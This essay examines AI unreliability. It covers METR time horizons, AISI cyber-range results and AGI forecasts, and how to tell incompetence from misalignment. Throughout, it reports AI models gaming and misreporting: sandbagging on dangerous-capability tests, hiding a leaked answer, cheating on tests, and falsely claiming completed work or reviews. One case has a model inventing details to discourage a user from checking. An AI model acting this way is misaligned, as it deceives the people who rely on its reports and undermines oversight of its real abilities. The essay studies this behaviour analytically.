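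Training pressure did not prevent this, even though AI research is close to the work that developers train their models to do well. But the model had a reason to score lower that it would not have had on an honest attempt, because a near-perfect score would have exposed its cheating. Training pressure toward good performance is strong evidence against sandbagging on everyday tasks, where a high score raises no concern, but weaker evidence on tests of dangerous abilities, where a high score does. Anthropic had already accepted part of this point in its Opus 4.6 report, which said that sandbagging was harder to rule out on sabotage tests than on mathematics and software.

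The prospect of being deployed less would not deter a model from deliberately submitting slightly worse work once, because one such submission would hardly change how widely a company uses it. On a test of dangerous abilities, a model may even have an incentive to fail, because a developer that sees it fail may judge it safe enough to use more widely. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model might see a benefit in doing badly on the company's tests of secret side tasks.

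A single transcript can't overturn the argument from a gradual trend, but that argument had become weaker by the time of Mythos Preview. The step up in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between earlier releases, so Anthropic gave less weight to its experience with previous models. Mythos Preview also did worse than Opus 4.6 on two tests, one of keeping a password secret and one of taking an action at a set low rate. Anthropic read the transcripts and found a mundane explanation for the second result. The model tended to second-guess its method for deciding whether to act when the method's result was to act.

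Anthropic's system card describes a similar case from an earlier version of Mythos Preview. The model accidentally saw the answer to a problem in a database search, used it without saying so, and widened its stated margin of error to make it look "tight but not implausibly tight". In both cases the model was hiding an unfair advantage, but neither case shows a model pretending to be generally unreliable. In the database case, the model's written reasoning revealed what it had done.

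Anthropic remained moderately confident that sandbagging had not undermined its tests of Mythos Preview, but less confident than it had been for earlier models. Anthropic says that monitoring of the later Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, which is reassuring to the extent that monitoring can detect sandbagging.

Sandbagging is a poor explanation for most everyday errors, such as arithmetic slips and accidentally deleted files, because training strongly discourages them and the model gains nothing by them. It is a more serious possibility when a model does badly on a test of whether it could evade its developer's safeguards, and an inability argument may rely on that kind of test.

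### How quickly a limit can disappear

Even if a limit is real, the next model may not have it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network on which models practise attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but its successors broke in on every run they completed, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), so AISI was right not to count it as a failure.

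*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists most of the conditions that affect how far the result applies to real networks.

| Condition | How it bears on the result |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | The test measures what the models can do, not what they will do for the public |
| Automated protection ran, but no person or AI system responded to the attack | Easier than a network with active defenders |
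| The systems lacked recent security updates, and one Windows protection was off | Easier than a fully updated network |
| A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended | Easier than the planned test |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unlike most companies' networks, in ways that could help or hinder an attacker |
| The designers planted no way in | Harder than AISI's earlier ranges |
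| The models worked without human help | Harder than an attack with an expert guiding the model |

These conditions matter less when comparing the models, because AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers all three on the same range. The successors' results also show that the test was passable, so Sol did not fail because the task was impossible. A better scaffold or a larger budget might still have helped Sol, since AISI says that both could improve results on the range.

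The time allowed also affects the measured failure rate. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An evaluator who stopped every run after 24 hours would have recorded GPT-6 Astra as failing in at least half of its runs.

Small improvements on each step can add up to a sudden change like this one. If a job has 30 steps and the model cannot repair its mistakes, raising its success rate per step from 85% to 99% raises its chance of finishing from under 1% to 74%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports gains of roughly this size on some short, separate hacking challenges. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on one group, compared with 85% for Sol, and 100% on another, compared with 94%. On a third group, which tested evasion, the two were almost level at 52% and 51%.

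Fewer slips are probably not the whole explanation. On Zero Energy, the newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, also concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This is compatible with AISI's result, because Irregular tested different targets and the setup error on Zero Energy helped the models. But Irregular's finding can't be generalized to all hardened networks, since GPT-6 Astra did break into Zero Energy.

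OpenAI rated Sol "High" for cyber capability, one level below "Critical", and then could not rule out "Critical" for Astra. AISI's results support a "Critical" rating for both newer models. Sol's failures may have been good evidence about Sol, but a safety case for Astra could not have relied on them.

AISI was best placed to predict how long the limit would last, and it was also surprised. It spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive.

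## What unreliability implies for AGI timelines

How quickly such limits disappear also matters for forecasts of AGI. The usual argument that unreliability makes AGI more distant is that errors compound, so an agent that rarely slips on short tasks will often fail at long ones. Most jobs consist of long tasks, or of short ones that depend on each other, and an employer who has to check everything an agent does has not replaced a worker. On this view, AGI cannot arrive until AI is much more reliable, which will take a long time.

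The last step needs numbers, because "a long time" could mean two years or twenty. The most useful numbers come from METR, a Berkeley research nonprofit that measures how well AI agents work on their own.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can grade them. METR pays experienced professionals to do most of them and takes the average time of those who succeed as the length of the task. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon, and the 80% horizon comes from the same curve.

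A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent with this horizon may still be unable to do some two-hour pieces of an employee's work, because the people METR times are new to the task, as a freelancer would be, and METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. METR's current estimate for models released after 2023 is faster, at one doubling every 129 days (a little over four months), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that draws on METR's data file.

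### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of why agents fail at longer tasks. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

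S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and S(t) is the chance of success. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The same formula gives the horizon for any other success rate p. Setting S(t) equal to p and solving for t gives t = h × log₂(1/p), so:

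- the 80% horizon is h × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32h
- the 99% horizon is h × log₂(1/0.99), or 0.0145h

The 99% horizon is therefore about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. Horizons have to grow 69-fold, or 6.1 doublings, before an agent can do with 99% reliability what today's agent does half the time. That would take about two years if horizons double every four months and three and a half years if they double every seven. This assumes that horizons at all success rates grow at the same pace. METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80% and expects the same at higher success rates, but has not measured those.

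Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires another tenfold increase in time horizon, or 3.3 doublings. That takes about 13 months if horizons double every four months and almost two years if they double every seven. Rabanser and colleagues expect each nine to be about as hard as the last, which fits this steady exponential trend. At 99.999%, the top of the range they consider necessary for unsupervised high-stakes work, an agent's horizon would trail its 50% horizon by 16 doublings, or about five years at the faster pace and nine at the slower one.

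### How well the model fits

Ord's model overestimates the 80% horizons of two AI models that OpenAI released in 2025. METR measured the 50% horizon of GPT-5, released in August, at 2 hours 17 minutes. From that, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 26 minutes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released later that year, it predicts 52 minutes, but the measured figure was 30.

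Ord has since withdrawn the model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. Its shape parameter, k, is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents were all below 1 and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for people was about 0.37. Compared with Ord's original model, agents do better on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones, so their 99% horizons are probably shorter than he first calculated.

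The 99% horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. The table applies three curves to GPT-5's measured 50% horizon. The log-logistic curve is the kind METR fits, drawn here through GPT-5's two published horizons.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Doublings by which 99% trails 50% | Delay at four months per doubling | Delay at seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 44 minutes | 2 minutes | 6.1 | 2.0 years | 3.6 years |
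| Log-logistic | 26 minutes | 33 seconds | 7.9 | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 21 minutes | 7 seconds | 10.2 | 3.4 years | 5.9 years |

Nobody has measured these 99% horizons, and Ord calls them "deeply uncertain". METR does not report them because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. However, this uncertainty has a smaller effect on dates. The longest 99% horizon in the table is 17 times the shortest, but at the faster pace of growth the delays differ by only about a year and a half.

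METR's repeated runs show a more basic problem with treating failure as a random event that can happen at any minute. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every such task, it would succeed six times in a row on only one task in 64. Much of the apparent unreliability near the time horizon is therefore a difference between tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't.

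This mixture can also make a failure rate appear to fall during a task when it doesn't. If some tasks are easy and others hard, the hard ones account for most of the early failures, even when each task has a constant failure rate. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves the stronger result that a log-logistic or Weibull curve, however precisely measured, cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

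Zhao also tested whether a long task is just a series of short ones, using a chain of separately checkable steps that drew on lists in the prompt. The model Qwen3-8B got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but got the same 24 right in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to 48 steps. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on a longer version. The longer lists in the prompt appeared to be the biggest cause of both drops.

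On this evidence, multiplying success rates can underestimate how much errors compound. Zhao's result also suggests that splitting a long task could be a partial remedy. Errors fell back to the level of a short task when the second half of the chain became a separate task that started from a correct intermediate value. Both models are small and the task is artificial, so the effect may be weaker in frontier agents doing real work.

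### Current horizons and the limits of the test

Horizons have lengthened a great deal since GPT-5. The later figures here come from Metavert's reading of METR's data in October 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 26 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
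| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

Between GPT-5 and Mythos Preview, the 50% and 80% time horizons both grew more than sevenfold in about eight months, though the exact factors are unreliable because METR enlarged its set of tasks in between. Growth of that size makes an agent much more reliable at tasks of any fixed length, even if the proportional gap between its two horizons stays the same. GPT-5 had about a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, and Mythos Preview should complete one more than 80% of the time. The gap between the horizons has not closed, which is what people who stress unreliability would expect.

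Models are now close to the test's ceiling. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from about 5 to 61 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The raw results depend less on the choice of curve. Of 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

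Cheating makes the figures even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one case it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests. Its 50% horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts the attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if METR discards them and over 270 hours if METR counts them as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Metavert found no horizon in METR's data for any newer model, so the series stops before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.

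### Retries and cheap checking

An agent that fails a task can often try again, but the argument for later AGI assumes it can't. Under Ord's model, an agent needs 2^(t/h) attempts on average to succeed once, where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. That means two attempts for a task as long as the horizon, 32 for one five times as long, and 1,024 for one ten times as long.

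*Agent economics*, a forum post that builds on Ord's model, points out that the cost of a success therefore grows exponentially with task length, while the cost of human labour grows only linearly. If one attempt by an agent costs a twentieth of what a person would charge, retrying is cheaper than hiring the person for tasks up to 4.3 times the agent's horizon. Making the agent ten times cheaper again raises the limit only to 7.6 times the horizon, while doubling the horizon doubles the maximum task length.

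These calculations are too pessimistic about agents that notice and repair their own mistakes, because such agents don't have to start over. But they are too optimistic about tasks that an agent fails every time, because retrying won't help.

Retrying also requires a way to tell which attempt succeeded. Suppose an agent is right on 1% of its attempts and a checker accepts every right answer. If the checker also accepts 1% of the wrong answers, about half of the answers it accepts will be wrong. If it accepts no wrong answers, everything it accepts is right, however unreliable the agent is. The quality and price of the checking can therefore matter more than the agent's success rate.

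Computer-checked mathematics comes close to the ideal case. Claude did not have to be reliable for the check of the Riemann proof to work. It could make any number of false starts, because a wrong step in the final version would have failed the check. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but that takes far less work than reading the proof.

Software is similar where tests capture what the user wants. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) finds that agents complete projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, such as when finding security flaws or making a program run faster. In one benchmark, agents can now recreate complex programs that would take a person weeks, without seeing the source code. Agents do significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

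Automatic checks are less useful the easier they are to cheat. Metavert reports that on METR's tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. If people check the work instead, their time limits the speedup. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it argued that agents were unlikely to make AI research ten times faster within six months, partly because understanding and correcting an agent's code would often take more than 10% of the time needed to write it. If review takes a tenth of the original time, the work cannot go more than ten times faster, even if the agent finishes its part instantly.

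### Research that is hard to check

The argument that unreliability will delay AGI is weakest in mathematics and parts of programming, where answers are easy to check. Many forecasts of early AGI depend on AI doing AI research, because AI that improves itself could make progress much faster. Some of that research is easy to check, such as whether a program runs faster, but judging whether a research question has been answered well is much harder.

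Kirgis and colleagues tested the harder kind in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The papers' authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, contrasts this with the many benchmarks on which agents make progress because success is easy to verify. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may grade an answer harshly if it takes a different approach from theirs. Still, they know the subject better than almost any other grader.

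In October 2026 Epoch AI ran a test with a clearer measure of success, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

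Unreliability in the narrow sense does not explain this result well. The models could run experiments to weed out bad ideas, and they still did not find a method as good as the human one. That is more like a missing capability than one that works only some of the time. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, which is a reliability problem and adds to the work of checking them. Both studies are better evidence for later AGI than a list of careless mistakes, because they test something AI would have to do to speed up its own development.

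### Slow adoption and faster research

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers behind the reliability metrics, see unreliability as one reason AI has not yet had rapid effects on the labour market. In their essay with Rabanser, they distinguish tools that assist a person from systems that act alone. A coding assistant can be wrong fairly often because a programmer reviews its suggestions, but an agent that runs an industrial plant alone cannot. Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as part of the stage where companies turn a capable model into a usable product. Human, social and organisational obstacles come after that, so even a reliable product may spread slowly.

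This is a strong argument about when AI will change the economy but a weaker one about when AGI will arrive, because hospitals and banks might not let an AGI act alone until years after it exists. AI companies can also use unreliable agents in their own research earlier than most customers can, since they have experts to catch mistakes and can test the results directly.

Forecasters who expect early AGI focus on that internal use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised that figure to about 75%. Despite the shortfall, the group shifted its forecasts to earlier dates during the year.

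In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. The term marks the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Part of the change came from a lower estimate of how reliable an AI programmer has to be. Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years of human work to one. With the horizon doubling every four months, that cut brings the date forward by only about six months.

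By August the group had come to doubt the whole approach. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and that people disagree sharply about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, with revenue as another guide.

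The largest change came in November, after METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

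In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

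METR's finding is the best available evidence of a recent acceleration, but the forecast relies heavily on it. Most of the tests behind the score have clear goals and checkable results, so the score may not reflect the open-ended work that agents did badly in the two research studies. The 80% share is explicitly a guess, and the public version of METR's report omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the cause.

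Projected horizons depend heavily on the acceleration. If the 80% horizon doubles every four months from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in April 2026, as in the older trend, it will reach about 100 hours by the end of 2027. That is two and a half working weeks, far short of the year that Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need. If it doubles every two months, it will reach about 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Neither figure is a forecast, since a benchmark score could rise twice as fast without halving the doubling time of horizons. But an early date requires either that horizons grow faster than METR has measured or that an automated coder needs a horizon of less than a year.

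*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects divided reactions to METR's report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while many sceptics raise objections.

### How far today's errors should move a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose someone gives even odds to "early" AGI, within about five years, and "late" AGI, some time after that. This person thinks that models as unreliable as today's had a 90% chance of existing now if AGI is late and an 80% chance if it is early. The numbers are invented, but the second one is high for a reason. With horizons doubling every four months, a model three years before the goal has 1/512 of the horizon it needs, so it will fail often even if AGI is early. The probability of late AGI after seeing the unreliability is:

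(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

The evidence moves the forecast only from 50% to 53%, because the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.9 to 0.8, is close to 1. Reaching 75% would take about nine independent pieces of evidence of the same strength. Nine screenshots of models making simple mistakes would not count as such, because once people know that models make these mistakes, each further example adds very little.

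The result depends on how soon the earlier date is. If it were next month, today's unreliability would be much less likely under that view, perhaps 10%, and the same calculation would give a 90% probability to the later date. Current errors are therefore strong evidence against AGI within weeks, weaker evidence against AGI in 2027, and almost no evidence about whether it arrives in 2030 or 2040.

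A change in the trend could move the forecast much further. Suppose reliability has a 60% chance of stalling for a year if AGI is late, but only a 20% chance if it is early. A year-long stall would then raise the probability of late AGI from 50% to 75%, while continued improvement would lower it to 33%.

The trend is therefore more informative than the current level, but it doesn't settle the matter. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the recent faster growth, notes that the pace could be temporary, or that models could max out the benchmarks without becoming AGI. The most useful signs to watch are whether 80% horizons keep doubling on tasks longer than METR's current ones, and whether the next few generations of models still fail at open-ended research. METR needs new tasks to measure the first, and the slow gains in consistency on the Princeton tests are a reason not to assume that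 the doubling will continue.

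## Telling incompetence from misalignment

The models in Epoch's training-method experiment fell short of the human result and then overstated their own. The shortfall looks like a lack of ability. The overstatement could also come from a lack of ability, or it could be a sign of misalignment. The difference matters because a lack of ability should go away as models become more capable, while misaligned models may only get better at pursuing the wrong goal.

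Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a payment form and run the tests. The agent reports that the form works and all the tests pass, but the log shows that no test ever ran. This false report could have at least three causes:

- **Inability.** The agent lost track of a long job, or misread the output of a command that had crashed, and reported what it took to be true.
- **A badly chosen training reward.** During training, graders who saw only the final report gave higher scores when it mentioned passing tests. The agent learned to write such reports whether or not it had run the tests.
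- **An unwanted aim.** The agent is trying to get the developer to accept the code and stop looking. If a false report did not work, it would try something else.

An unwanted aim and a habit learned from a bad reward both count as misalignment, but they lead to different predictions. A habit should appear mainly in situations that resemble training, while an aim can also guide behaviour in new situations, by whatever means work there. The two can overlap, since a model rewarded for convincing reports might eventually come to aim at convincing people.

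A bad result alone does not show whether incompetence or misalignment caused it, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident. A misaligned system may also happen to cause no harm. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that if people treat every harmful outcome as evidence of misalignment, the term becomes a catch-all explanation for failure.

### Four tests

Four questions help to separate the causes, though no single answer is decisive.

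| Question | If the cause is inability | If the cause is a bad reward | If the cause is an unwanted aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the error favour looking successful? | Not especially | Usually | When that serves the aim |
| Does it disappear when someone asks directly? | Only if the question prompts a fresh check | Often | Not if the truth would defeat the aim |
| Does the model show elsewhere that it knew better? | No | Often | Usually |
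| What happens as models become more capable? | It shrinks | It persists where graders cannot tell good work from good-looking work | It may grow or become harder to detect |

An agent that merely loses track of its work should sometimes report a failure that never happened. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, found reporting errors in only one direction. Nine reports were not supported by the logs, and all nine claimed completion. The 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure were all consistent with the logs. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found a similar imbalance in Qwen3-32B. The model answered a question it usually gets wrong in 20% of cases, and refused one it usually gets right in only 3.4%.

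The tendency of errors in final reports to overstate success is weaker evidence of misalignment than it seems. An agent that wrongly believes its work is unfinished will carry on and may discover its mistake, while one that wrongly believes it has finished will stop and write its report. Innocent errors in final reports would therefore also tend to overstate success. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much errors vary between runs, which is a separate matter from their direction.

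The easiest test is to ask the agent directly. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, reports that models that left a job incomplete typically say so at once when he asks whether they followed all the instructions. This suggests they are not defending a lie. But a model may instead be agreeing with a user who sounds suspicious, so the developer should ask the same question about jobs the agent did finish.

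It is harder to find out how often agents admit to making false claims about their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) classifies 339 false or unsupported claims from real coding sessions, 69.3% of which overstated the success of the work. The sample includes only cases in which the agent admitted fault, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents do so.

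Some models do keep up the pretence. A commenter in the online discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* cites an incident from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Mythos Preview had never started part of a job, and when the user asked why it was taking so long, it invented technical details and said that checking on the work would delay it. Discouraging the user from checking is closer to pursuing an aim, at least within that conversation, than omitting something and correcting it when asked.

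The log can also show whether the agent had the relevant facts. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment. The agent found this only after the user complained that the errors were still there, so the report looks like an overconfident mistake. Greenblatt describes a more suspicious case, in which a set-up script printed errors when it failed, but the agent told him the job was done. When he asked about it later, the agent already knew of the failure.

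A model can read a fact without it affecting what the model writes. Written reasoning is better evidence. For example, an early version of Mythos Preview planned in its reasoning to give a margin of error that would not look suspicious. A model's later explanation of its behaviour is weaker evidence. Greenblatt doubts that asking Opus 4.5 why it stopped early is much more informative than asking another AI to read the transcript.

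### Whether false reports decline with capability

To answer the last question, an evaluator has to compare several models on the same jobs. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of billing software. All the files for a job fitted in each model's context window, so no model lacked the room to read them. The researchers compared the final reports with the logs, counting a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file.

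The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed in its report to have done a complete review or did not mention the gap, although the prompt had asked it to explain how it chose what to review.

| Model | Runs in which it opened every file | Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 83% |
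| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 95% |

Fable 5 opened every file almost twice as often as Sonnet 5, but it was only slightly more candid about the reviews it left incomplete. Sol and Luna differ in the same way. If inability alone caused false reports, they should have become less common as unfinished work did. Opus 5 was noticeably more candid than Fable 5, which suggests that training affects candour separately from capability.

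The false reports also concealed real failures. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues make no inference about intent, so their figures measure how often agents mislead, but not why.

Inability also becomes a less plausible explanation for misbehavior as models improve. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reported incidents, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may have misunderstood its instructions, or it may have been pursuing something else. The study scores such behavior as ordinary error by default when the evidence is unclear, but notes that misunderstanding is less likely to be the cause once models reliably understand such instructions.

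### The agent whose tests never ran

The developer with the broken payment form should start by checking what ran. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) studied four coding agents, and the researchers could read the actions of two, Claude Code and Codex CLI. These two ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps. An agent that runs no tests may therefore be unusual, at least when the task asks for new tests.

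Agents may more often test one version of a program and deliver another. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. An agent could make that mistake innocently by forgetting a late edit.

Suppose an agent reports running tests, but its log contains none. When asked, it admits this at once, and it correctly confirms that it ran the tests on other jobs. Its false reports appear mainly on jobs that no automatic checker grades. This suggests a flawed training reward. Inability would be more likely if the agent also reported failures that never happened, or if a crashed command had printed something that looked like a pass. An unwanted aim would be more likely if the agent repeated the lie under questioning, altered the log or behaved well only when it expected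 a check.

A reward can produce this kind of behaviour without any plan to deceive a user. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, which includes a model trained to predict the output of software tools. The model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

### Greenblatt's argument

Greenblatt disagrees with the many people, especially at AI companies, who believe that current models genuinely try to do what they are supposed to do. In his experience, models oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. On very hard jobs they often cheat without making this clear in their reports.

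He sees these behaviours mostly on work that is large, difficult or hard to check automatically. His evidence comes mainly from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often running for long periods without supervision. He expects fewer problems in ordinary programming where a person works closely with the model. He has seen Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of very hard task.

In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets some parts continue while others wait, and to make the program interruptible at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones. The model added no way to interrupt the program and ran no new tests. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions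 for compatibility. When asked whether it had actually made the conversion, it answered that it had not. Greenblatt then told it to remove the old versions, and it again did only part of the work without mentioning that the rest was unfinished.

He regards this case as a mixture of misalignment and limited ability. He suggests that models more broadly seek apparent success because of how developers grade hard-to-check work in training. One commenter explains that training can favour real success over apparent success only if the grader can tell them apart, and that when it can't, apparent success is usually easier to produce.

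Greenblatt tried to correct the behaviour with a checklist, a second agent as reviewer, and software that kept the model from stopping until it declared the checklist complete. The model sometimes declared it complete when it wasn't. His measures for specific problems solved one about 80% of the way and another about 50%. Reviewers helped, but persuasive write-ups sometimes misled them too.

He attributes most of the behaviour to something like subconscious habits and motivated reasoning, and does not claim that the models have coherent misaligned goals or are deliberately sabotaging his work. He gives a 70% chance that within a year these particular problems will have shrunk greatly, and a 45% chance that they will have almost disappeared. Those odds apply to tasks that are as hard for future models as his are for current ones. He thinks similar behaviour will very probably persist on questions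 where even experts disagree about the answer.

The essay is one person's account of unusually demanding use, and its explanation of the behaviour is partly speculative, but larger studies support its description. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from randomly chosen coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. This shows that the problem extends beyond Greenblatt's own projects, but not that over a third of the jobs failed, since a single such claim can be minor.

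### The case that models mean well

The most detailed reply in the discussion comes from an AI company employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned". The employee accepts most of Greenblatt's description and found the behaviour more common than expected, but compares today's models with what people feared a few years ago. The employee argues that current models do not persistently pursue harmful goals, scheme against their overseers or try to influence the world beyond their assigned task, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. On this view, their lapses come from learned habits, which are easier to detect than a strategy would be.

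The commenter also argues that someone who treats each new fault as bad news about alignment should treat the absence of a feared fault as good news.

How good this news is depends on what a person expected. Greenblatt replies that he would probably have given models at the level of Mythos Preview only about a 2% chance of scheming, so its apparent absence hardly changes his view. He agrees that current models are very unlikely to be scheming, but says he was wrong to expect that obvious cheating would be fairly easy to train away. The two therefore disagree less about what models do than about what to call it and how reassuring it is.

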